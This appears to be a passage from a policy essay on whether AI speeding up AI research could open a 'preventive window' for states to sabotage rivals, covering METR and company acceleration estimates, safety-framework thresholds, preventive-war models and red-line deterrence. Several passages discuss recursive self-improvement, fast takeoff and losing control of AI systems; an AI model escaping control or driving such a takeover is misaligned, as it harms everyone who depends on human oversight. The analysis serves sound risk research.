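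The two models rest on different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small tests, better software lets them run more tests on the same chips, and the bottleneck eases as AI improves. If they have to test ideas on systems close to the size of the newest ones, the experiments grow along with those systems and the bottleneck remains. The data also come from a period when nearly all researchers were human, so they don't show how a laboratory would use its chips if it had far more researchers than it could run experiments for.

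Experts looking at the same trends expect very different outcomes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about automated AI research held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some participants saw a path to full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw a mundane extension of the tools researchers already use.

### What the companies and METR measured in 2026

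By autumn 2026 there was more evidence, but it was mixed. In October, Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about one of its newest models. The report found no significant "end-to-end" acceleration of AI research and development, from idea to finished model. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

How much people's continued involvement matters depends on what they do. Suppose people are involved in nine out of ten of a company's code changes. If they write most of the code themselves, AI is doing little, but if they only approve what AI has written, the company has already automated most of its programming.

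Programming is only one part of research. If deciding what to try and waiting for results take up most of the time, a company can automate nearly all of its coding without speeding up its research much.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the research vice-president who leads development of the Gemini models, sounded more impressed, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so it covers AI-assisted as well as fully autonomous research. Two days earlier, Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, had reported Kavukcuoglu's remarks on the company's podcast that AI agents now controlled an undisclosed share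 of DeepMind's computing budget and decided which experiments to run with it for the next Gemini model. Kavukcuoglu also said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

These statements are compatible. AI can be a major factor in a company's progress without yet having raised its overall pace much, especially if progress would otherwise have slowed as the problems got harder. DeepMind may also have changed between the two statements. The agents' control of computing power may matter more than either statement to someone watching for a recursion, because it gives AI part of the job of choosing what to investigate, which is one of the tasks that could be holding up the rest.

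The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

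METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, so it is weaker evidence about open-ended research, where researchers must also decide what counts as success. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the limit to well-specified tasks.

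The main measurement behind the estimate was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

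METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was quite uncertain about this too, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

By Amdahl's law, if AI is 100 times as fast as people, a twofold speed-up corresponds to automating roughly half the work. But part of any improvement comes from using more chips. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from chips, and that half continued at its old rate, software research would have to go three times as fast to double the total, which corresponds to automating about two thirds of the work. In either case, Anthropic would still be at a stage where automating more of the work raises speed fairly slowly, and most of the possible speed-up would be yet to come.

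Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the rest of AI research could be automated soon. He points out that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on automation and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and would plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

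Extrapolating like this requires assuming a shape for the curve. A straight line reaches 100% on a particular date, as in the first of the two imaginary laboratories, while a curve that keeps halving the remaining work gets closer to 100% but never reaches it. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that research could still run into a bottleneck. Anthropic redacted the discussion of bottlenecks, which is the analysis that would help most in judging this.

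Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, but METR was free to publish its general conclusions about risk. METR said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. The redacted evidence may well strengthen the case for acceleration, as Mowshowitz suspects, but the people who saw it were evidently still unsure.

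Forecasters had not done especially well either. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its own documents, Anthropic had estimated 1.5 or more about six weeks before the METR report, and then about 1.7. Including more of the company's unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could still argue that the rate of progress had risen once, when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and had otherwise stayed the same. A foreign government without access to the unreleased models could therefore conclude that the company's progress was steady when it was accelerating.

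OpenAI published its own study, *Research acceleration* (2026), on November 18. It covers the inputs to research, such as how much staff use AI agents and what the agents cost compared with human labor; the process, including what researchers think of the tools; and the outputs, including lines of code, numbers of experiments and scores on OpenAI's version of the capability index. The subtitle, "The jagged frontier", refers to the agents' still uneven performance.

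OpenAI's earlier claim that its agents do three days' work for each day its human researchers do is about labor, which is an input to research rather than an output. If all of this labor replaced work that people would otherwise have done, and nothing else held the research up, research would go about four times as fast. If some of the labor goes into extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run, the speed-up could be much smaller. Counts of lines of code have the same weakness. Scores on a capability index are closer to what a rival would care about, but they rise for many reasons, including buying more chips.

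### The companies' own thresholds

AI developers have also tried to say in advance how much automation would be dangerous in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that require extra precautions at certain levels of capability. These levels correspond to quite different degrees of automation.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for acceleration and another for automation. A model reaches the first once developers have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Based on the findings in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, Argon would reach neither level. The second level resembles an intelligence recursion but adds a limit on cost. This is useful because a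 model that could replace a research team only at a thousand times the cost would not give anyone a sudden lead.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, also has two levels. A model is "High" if it helps research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI describes the Critical level as fully automated AI research. By Amdahl's law, though, a laboratory with AI that is 100 times as fast as people would reach the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition with only about 81% of its work automated and people still doing the rest.

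A limit on the speed of progress may have an advantage over one that applies only when the last human task disappears. If progress follows the steep version of the curve, a company that waits for full automation will have very little time left. A limit on speed takes effect earlier and also covers a laboratory that never quite automates everything. However, OpenAI would know it had exceeded the limit only after several months of very fast progress.

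Even a numerical limit can be hard to apply, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 illustrates. The company measures itself against a twofold speed-up. In its public report in August, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than that. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

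In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the later assessment. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that Anthropic appears to have passed the level its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

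So a company with complete access to its own records and an evaluator with weeks of unusually good access could not agree on whether research had passed a given speed. Neither side had to be careless for them to disagree, because with an estimate of 1.97 and an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, the answer depends on which indicator one trusts and whether one rounds up.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Research had perhaps doubled in speed, but as far as either could tell, the danger of losing control had not risen comparably. A rival that attacked because of that speedup would have acted before the danger became serious. If it waited until the danger was evident, research might by then be moving many times faster, leaving it less time to act.

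## The preventive window

A preventive window is the period in which a state can still stop a rival's rise and has reason to try. For example, a government might learn that a rival's AI program will soon leave its own far behind. It could attack while an attack would still work, or accept a much stronger rival later. MAIM assumes that such a window will open and that governments will notice it. Critics such as Mazarr expect AI to advance too gradually for that. The theory of preventive war suggests that they are partly right. Whether a window opens depends on how far and how fast power shifts, and a large, fast shift can still be smooth.

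### Why a rising state's promises fail

War is destructive, so two states that agree about who would probably win should prefer a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. If they split what they are disputing 80 to 20, each gets the share it could expect from fighting, without the destruction.

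The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gave two main reasons why rational governments might fight. They may misjudge each other, because each has secrets and a motive to bluff. Or they may see a deal that both prefer to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Fearon calls this second reason a commitment problem, and it explains preventive war. A rising state can promise to treat its neighbor well, but once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more, and no court can hold it to its word. The declining state foresees this and may fight while its chances are still good.

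This can happen even if neither government is aggressive or mistaken. The declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders were watching Russia's army grow. A stronger Russia might never have invaded them, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

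The LessWrong essay argues that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of war in the years before one state develops superintelligence. These problems also strengthen Hendrycks and Khoja's point about Russia's distrust of American promises. On Fearon's account, an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would fail even if Russia believed it was sincere, because the United States could still demand better terms whenever it liked.

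### How far and how fast power has to shift

Powell (2006) generalized the commitment problem. Two sides that avoid a war keep what it would have destroyed, and the rising side can offer that surplus to the declining side in return for peace. Peace breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus.

A simple version shows how speed matters. Everything the two states are competing over, now and in the future, has a total value of 1. War destroys a share *d* of it, and the winner takes the rest. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*₀, and a war *k* years from now with probability *p*ₖ. Governments value distant benefits less than near ones, so each year of delay multiplies a benefit's value by a discount factor, δ, which is less than 1.

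War today is worth (1 − *d*)*p*₀ to the declining state. If it waits, the most it can hope for is that the rising state gives it everything for *k* years and afterwards keeps only what it could win by force. By then the rising state could win (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*ₖ) of what remains, and nobody would believe a promise to accept less. Measured from today, the declining state can therefore get at most:

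best possible peace = 1 − δ^*k*(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*ₖ)

War is worth more to it than this, and peace cannot hold, when:

(1 − *d*)(*p*₀ + δ^*k*(1 − *p*ₖ)) > 1

Suppose war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the discount factor is 0.9, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60% today to 10% later. War today is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original stakes to that state.

| Years the fall takes | Best possible peace | Left side of the condition | Can peace hold? |
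|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 1.128 | No |
| 2 | 0.417 | 1.063 | No |
| 3 | 0.475 | 1.005 | No, but only just |
| 4 | 0.528 | 0.952 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.905 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.731 | Yes |

If the fall takes three years, the declining state does slightly better by going to war than by accepting even the most generous deal the rising state could keep. If the fall takes four years, a deal is possible because the declining state gets an extra year of good terms before the bad ones begin.

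The size of the fall matters as much as its speed. If the chance of winning fell only to 30%, war would be worthwhile only if the fall took about eight months or less, and a fall to 40% would never be enough. The amount war would destroy also matters. If war destroyed only a tenth of what was at stake, a fall from 60% to 10% would justify war even if it took a little over five years. If war destroyed a third or more, the same fall would not justify war however fast it was. Nobody knows the real values for the United States and China, so these figures can only show how the answer changes when one of the values changes.

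The lead doesn't have to last to be dangerous, either. If the rising state can use a short lead to win a lasting advantage, catching up a year later would do little to help the declining state.

### When the shift is smooth

The condition compares the beginning and end of a shift, so it can hold even if the shift is gradual. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by the same amount each year, from 60% to 43%, then 27%, then 10%. No single year's fall is enough to make war worthwhile, but the three together are. The left side of the condition is 0.89 for the first year alone, slightly lower for the second and third, and 1.005 for all three combined.

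Krainin (2015) similarly found, with a more general model, that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war. So a gradual rise in danger does not by itself remove the motive for sabotage, because a government that can see where a series of small steps is leading may object to the first one.

The smoothness of the shift has more effect on when a state would attack. If the declining state's chance of winning fell evenly over two years instead of three, the window would be open at the start and would close after about five and a half months. By then its chance of winning would be a little below 50%, low enough that a deal could offer it more than war, even though most of the shift was still to come.

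Now suppose the chance of winning stayed at 60% for two years and then fell to 10% overnight, on a date everyone knew. The declining state could safely wait until just before that date, because its chance of winning would not fall before then. It would have two years to negotiate, issue warnings and prepare.

If there is a danger threshold, a state therefore has more time to decide, provided it knows where the jump in power will come. If power shifts evenly, the best time to attack may be early, before the rival has done anything alarming. This is a difficulty for MAIM, because its main trigger, an intelligence recursion, comes late in AI development. A state that waited for its rival to start one might no longer gain by fighting.

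Many shifts would fall between these cases. Krainin also found that a power shift may lead to war only after some delay, and AI could easily produce such a delay. If the military balance changed little for ten years and then tipped over the next two, the preventive window could still open near the end. The submarine example in the previous section followed this pattern.

### What the calculation leaves out

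The calculation's largest omission is a loss of control over AI that harms both states. It assumes that one state gains whatever the other loses, apart from the damage of war itself. Suppose that a war now would end the rival's project whoever won, and that letting the project continue carried some risk of destroying everything after the fourth year. In the four-year case above, where peace could otherwise hold, a risk of about 26% would make war the better choice for the declining state.

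The same risk gives the rising state a reason to stop, since it would lose everything too. If both governments put the risk that high, they could agree to slow down without either having to trust the other's generosity. The danger arises when one government sees a reckless gamble and the other sees a safe project. Their dispute would then come from a difference in what each side knows or believes, which Fearon treats as the other main cause of war.

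Sabotage also differs from the all-or-nothing war in the calculation. The attacker would sacrifice far less, and would usually only delay the rival. Levy, a scholar of preventive war, points out that even limited shifts in power can lead a state to use force, sometimes through a limited strike. A cyberattack that set a rival back a year might be attractive long before a war would be. But the attacker would face the same choice again once the rival had rebuilt, and the rival might by then have hidden or dispersed its project.

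A state that is falling behind also has other options, such as stealing the leader's models or building better ones. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This example weakens their critics' case and, to some extent, the case for hardening as a remedy, because a government with no mild options left must choose between severe ones and surrender.

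### Fast and slow transitions

For the reason just given, the weakest part of Mazarr's case for calm is his claim that superintelligence will come through many small steps. He also thinks the steps will take longer than some advocates of MAIM expect, and that many advantages will take years to have practical effects, because people have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the goods. He thinks events in some fields, including biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. If a rapid advance in AI took ten years to change the military balance, a deal could hold.

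Mazarr also expects the advances to be uneven, so that neither country gains in every field at once. That should help when each country leads in something the other needs. If American AI were better at finding submarines and Chinese AI were better at designing and building drones, for example, neither country would be in general decline. Unevenness is less reassuring if one field can decide the outcome. A country that led only in attacking nuclear command systems would still have a frightening advantage.

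Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. In the worked example, that is about the worst speed for peace, because a shift completed in one, two or three years is fast enough to make war worthwhile and slow enough for a state to act before it is complete. But their estimate covers only producing superintelligence, and power also depends on what the leader builds with it. If a recursion took two years and fielding the resulting weapons took another two, the whole shift would take four years, and peace could hold.

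Jason Ross Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, worries that the time available could be much shorter. MAIM needs a period in which a state can detect progress and respond to it, but a breakthrough could be over before a rival's intelligence agencies understood what was happening. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" that lasts minutes, hours or days. A rival would have the strongest possible motive to stop such a takeoff but no chance of doing so once it had begun, so a government that feared one would have to act beforehand, on suspicion.

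Some experts doubt that slower AI development is safer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, presents several opposing views. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks faster development would shorten the dangerous period if rivals could observe it. She also hopes AGI itself would help governments foresee how a crisis might escalate.

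Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If each year of ambiguity carried a 2% risk of war through miscalculation, the total risk would be about 26% over fifteen years and 45% over thirty. Shortening the ambiguous period to three years would be safer than letting it last fifteen only if haste raised the yearly risk less than fivefold. By late 2026, Kreps's estimate looks too long given the acceleration described in the previous section, so the ambiguous period may be shorter than Kreps feared, whatever governments decide.

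In the same collection, Miles Brundage regards speed as a danger in itself because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. He points to the time they give outsiders to test new models. Companies sometimes used to hold a model back for many months, but by 2025 external testing typically took days or weeks. He acknowledges that better procedures explain part of the change. If haste explains the rest, a faster race also increases the risk of losing control, which gives rivals another reason to attack.

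Kreps proposes both speed and openness, but speed may come without openness, and Arnold fears fast progress that rivals can't see. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. American companies are not very open either, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

Separating AI progress from the power gap between states resolves part of the disagreement. Two countries can keep a deal as easily as before if they advance quickly but together, while even a slow advance by one alone can tip the balance of power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses this distinction to set out the case for MAIM as a recommendation. Under this argument, the safest likely path is for the United States and China to raise their AI capabilities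 slowly and together, under a continuing threat of sabotage. Advancing together protects the balance, and advancing slowly gives people time to keep the systems under control.

### The hair trigger

In practice the declining state may have to guess when its position will worsen, though the discussion so far has assumed that it knows. Rehman and colleagues argued that MAIM could become "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because nobody could easily tell when a rival's AI had reached the critical moment. Each side would study the other's projects so anxiously that it might mistake an ordinary step for the decisive one. The fear that sabotage would no longer work against a rival with superintelligence adds to the pressure to act on poor evidence.

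Even a small chance of a breakthrough can give a state reason to fight, as a small change to the earlier example shows. Suppose the two states divide the benefits of peace 60 to 40, in line with their chances in a war, and a breakthrough could cut the declining state's share to 10% at any time, without warning. With the same costs of war and discount factor as before, the declining state would do better to fight at once if it thought the chance of such a breakthrough was more than about 3.5% a year.

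The rising state could make peace more attractive by conceding more. If it gave its rival all the benefits until the breakthrough, and afterwards kept only what it could win by force, the rival would tolerate up to about a 29% chance of a breakthrough each year. No government is likely to concede that much. But the gap between this figure and the earlier one shows that the rival's threshold for acting could be higher if the leading state were willing to make larger concessions.

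Arnold describes how the fear could reinforce itself. Each side expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks that side is close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it had better attack first. The motive has then changed from prevention to preemption. In Levy's account, a government that preempts doesn't want a war but feels it has no choice.

This spiral works, however, only if striking first brings a real military advantage. In his 1995 paper, Fearon argued that no peaceful settlement can hold if going first, rather than second, improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of what is at stake. He doubted that this had often caused wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not conclude that one side would attack regardless of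 any deal. He thought the advantage of going first more often leaves less room for a deal when something else has already gone wrong.

Striking first would bring less advantage against a data center than against nuclear missiles. If the United States disabled China's largest AI project, China could still fire missiles at American data centers the next day, because its missiles do not depend on the project. Neither side could therefore protect its own AI by attacking the other's first. The pressure to attack quickly would come mainly from the rival's progress, and it would be greatest if superintelligence could block an attack as soon as it existed. In Mazarr's view of progress, defenses also take years to build, so superintelligence would not bring immediate protection and the pressure would be lower.

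Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into attacking early or by mistake. They answer that any race to superintelligence would carry this danger, with or without MAIM, and that their proposed talks, inspections and graduated responses would reduce it. They are right that a government can be tempted to attack without a doctrine, but a doctrine can still increase the danger if it leads officials to prepare attacks, expect them from the other side and treat delay as weakness. Whether MAIM would reduce the danger or add to it depends largely on whether the inspections are in place before the threats, which are much quicker to arrange.

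### Nuclear weapons as a limit on the shift

Fearon argued in the RAND collection that AI would probably not shift power very far between nuclear states. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety from invasion depended on the size of its army and economy compared with its enemy's. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. It would remain so even if AI made the American economy many times larger.

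To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a country would have to destroy almost all of its enemy's weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. In a first strike, thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and the attacker couldn't run a realistic test beforehand. The target country could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or move its weapons unpredictably. If the attacker's missile defenses became very good, the target country could use nuclear torpedoes or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

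This is a partial answer to the submarine calculation in the previous section, which assumed that the attacker knew how good its sensors were. A real attacker would have only an untested estimate, and could lose several cities if it were wrong. Many of Fearon's countermeasures also use existing technology, so a country could adopt them without having advanced AI. That matters because Hendrycks and Khoja expect a leader in AI to field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them.

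Some of the countermeasures are alarming, though. A world in which nuclear powers hide bombs in each other's cities would hardly seem stable. Fearon expects that efforts to restore the ability to retaliate could lead to dangerous arms races. He also allows that a country with a large enough advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while, by disabling an enemy's military communications. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten people on their own, so his argument does not address that motive for sabotage.

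In terms of the earlier calculation, nuclear weapons let the declining state protect its survival even as its power falls, and they make war ruinous. If war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, the condition for preventive war fails for any shift in power, even one from certain victory to certain defeat. Two rational nuclear powers should therefore almost never choose all-out preventive war over AI.

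They might still choose sabotage. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection and a co-author of RAND's commentary on MAIM, points out that some attacks on AI would require little from the attacker. A government might try one even with a small chance of success. The main restraint would be the fear that the target could treat the sabotage as an act of war. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and the side that cares more can win. A country that believed it was about to lose its independence would accept a lot of risk, even if the belief was wrong.

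### What governments believe

Mueller's chapter centers on that last possibility. He argues that, for deterrence, the actual speed of progress toward AGI matters less than what leaders believe about it. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain a strategic monopoly has the same motive to attack as one who is right. Frelinger and Mueller trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

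Beliefs can also change faster than technology. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model built far more cheaply than comparable American ones. Arnold notes that the release shocked financial markets and that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 changed what people thought China could do, even though it gave China no immediate military advantage. Even if AI advances gradually, a series of such surprises could make officials feel that they had crossed a threshold.

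Mazarr's account of early 2026 suggests that neither government saw a decisive moment approaching. Chinese experts were thinking about a longer contest, in which less powerful open-source models could win China lasting influence as other countries came to rely on them. If officials on both sides still think this way, few people in either capital believe that their preventive window is open.

Beijing might not want to attack even if it expected the United States to reach AGI first. Mueller suggests that China could follow closely behind, let American companies pay for the pioneering work and then put the results to better use. Under such a plan, China would have reason to spy on those companies, but sabotaging them would defeat the purpose. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a privately owned AGI or use it well. Mueller offers these as possibilities, without evidence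 that Beijing has adopted the plan.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect both governments to take the danger more seriously. They say that many American national security analysts already understand the arguments for MAIM and that one should assume Chinese analysts are equally alert. The first claim is plausible, given Jacob Stokes's call to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centers, but the second is an assumption. Concern among analysts also doesn't mean that leaders will act on it, and there is little public reporting on what the leaders of either country privately expect.

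Mazarr's account also predates most of the 2026 evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Officials who assumed a gradual contest in the spring may have become less sure by the winter. Mazarr allows that their views could change if a single, profound threshold emerged, though he expects them to stay calm because they will see that progress is slow and uneven. The calculation suggests one reason to doubt this, since a government could accept that progress was gradual, work out that it would be far behind in two years, and conclude that it had only a few months to act.

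## Drawing a red line on a gradual rise

A government that expects to fall behind has a reason to act early, but deterrence should make acting unnecessary. Deterrence works only if the rival knows where to stop. If AI research speeds up a little every month, no particular month stands out as the point to stop.

### Why threats attach to conspicuous points

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped much of the Cold War thinking on deterrence, explained why this is a problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). A state threatens to punish an act in order to prevent it. If the rival acts anyway, the threat has failed, and carrying it out will usually hurt both sides. Both would then be glad to conclude that nobody had really crossed the line, and a vague line lets them do so. The rival can see this in advance, so a vague line weakens a threat before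 anyone tests it.

Schelling therefore advised tying threats to visible actions, even harmless ones. For example, a law might punish people for carrying weapons rather than for using them. For AI, this means threatening a rival over a data center or a research method, because outsiders cannot observe a "bid for dominance" that exists partly in officials' minds.

Conspicuous lines also help rivals who can't negotiate. In a war, each side shows its limits mostly by what it does, and the other has to guess the rule. Schelling suggests a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if they all write the same thing. They may specify any size, target or number. Schelling predicts that people who choose a simple, all-or-none limit will match one another, while those who choose anything else will match few others or none. A focal point is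 a choice that people expect each other to make without having discussed it.

Both sides kept to such a limit on poison gas during the Second World War. Schelling compares "no gas" with "some gas" in passages from a later book, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces. A rule allowing gas only against soldiers, or only in defense, might have made sense, but it would have raised questions about how much, where and when, and neither side could have relied on the other to answer them the same way.

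By this standard, fully autonomous AI research is a better red line than its critics acknowledge. "No people" is an all-or-none condition, like "no gas". A state that accepted 95% automation would struggle to explain why it objected to 96%. But the condition is hard to observe in practice, because a foreign government can't easily tell whether a laboratory's last few human reviewers affect the research.

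Focal points matter less when governments can talk. Schelling grants that, with enough time and lawyers, negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. Similarly, an arbitrary number can serve as a threshold once both sides have signed an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties. Those forms most need a line that both sides would recognize without having agreed on it.

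### Slicing

When no threshold stands out, a state can advance by salami tactics, taking steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response. The name goes back at least to the late 1940s. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), by the political scientist Richard Maass, the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of getting rival parties to cut off their own members like slices of salami.

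Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, illustrates the method with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight. Governments probe in the same way. One might send a plane across a border and call it an accident if anybody objects. If nobody does, the flight sets a precedent for the next one. The defending state lets the first flight pass because no sensible government starts a war over a pilot who got lost or a few drunken soldiers who wandered across the border.

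Maass finds that the tactic appeals most to states when retaliation would do serious harm, others are unlikely to reverse a gain, the gain is easy to make, and the state can calm fears about what it will take next. AI development fits this description well. Retaliating against a nuclear power is dangerous, and researchers cannot unlearn a discovery. Companies make progress through their ordinary business, and they can truthfully describe the next model as a product for office workers.

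MAIM's critics base their objection on this gradual rise. David Abecassis of MIRI expects AI's help to researchers to increase smoothly, which would make it hard to show at any point that a rival had crossed the line. Wildeford and Delaney call this MAIM's "salami slicing problem". In the IAPS essay, Delaney adds that the United States could slowly add chips and enlarge its training runs without ever producing a clear break. If each training run were 20% larger than the one before, the runs would be more than ten times larger after thirteen increases, even though the thirteenth increase would look much like the first.

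"Tactics" suggests a plan, but since companies can approach the line without meaning to, a rival can't read hostile intent into the steps.

### What a strike would have to undo

The objection seems conclusive if one looks at each step separately. Suppose that each step harms the defending state by 1 unit, and that launching a strike would harm it by 5, counting the risk of retaliation. Striking to prevent any single step would then do the state more harm than the step itself, so it would never make sense.

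But an attack on a data center may undo more than the latest improvement. After six steps the total harm is 6, and a strike that undid all six would prevent more harm than it caused. A rival that understood this could still advance step by step, but it would stop at five.

| What the strike does | Harm it removes or prevents | When it is worth a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Undoes the latest step | 1 | Never |
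| Undoes the last three steps | Up to 3 | Never |
| Undoes the last eight steps | Up to 8 | From the sixth step on |
| Prevents the next ten steps | 10 | Before the first step |

So small steps defeat deterrence only if the defending state is short-sighted, its strike would have little effect, or the rival does not believe the threat.

Short-sightedness is a realistic assumption. When officials propose an attack, allies and voters will ask what has changed since last month, and they are unlikely to be persuaded that many small changes have added up. Previous governments may also have accepted the earlier steps. Schelling notes that a state that lets something pass has tacitly agreed to it, which makes the next objection harder. If nobody objects when a rival's research doubles in speed, an attack over a further 10% increase will look arbitrary.

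If strikes have little effect, that is a bigger problem than slicing. A state whose sabotage undoes three steps but brings losses of 5 would be worse off for striking, however clear the line its rival had crossed. The amount of work an attack on an AI project would undo therefore matters at least as much as where the line is.

A red line helps most when the rival underestimates the defending state's willingness to strike. Suppose the defending state would lose 5 by striking, but the rival thinks it would lose 10. The rival expects to be safe until the tenth step, so it takes the sixth and is attacked. It would have avoided this had it known the true figure. Announcing a line at the fifth step might have prevented the attack by correcting the rival's estimate, though it would not have made the defending state any more willing to fight.

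The example assumes that every step does the same harm. If power shifts faster toward the end, as with sensors that hunt submarines, later steps do more harm and slicing works less well. Suppose the first step does harm of 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on. A state that could undo them all would strike at the third step, when the total reaches 6. Even a state that looked only at the latest step would strike, but not until the sixth, after absorbing harm of 15.

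Schelling also proposed a remedy, which is to divide the threat into small steps as well. A threat to end all aid if the recipient misuses any of it will not be believable, but a threat to cut a little after each small misuse may be. When the cumulative effect of many steps matters, a threat against each step can be more credible than one large threat at a critical point, which may be impossible to define anyway. Suppose that each step is worth 1 to the rival, and that a minor disruption sets the rival back 1.5 and the defending state 0.2. If every step is disrupted, the rival loses 0.5 each time, and the defending state gives up 0.2 to discourage harm of 1 without having to define where the danger begins.

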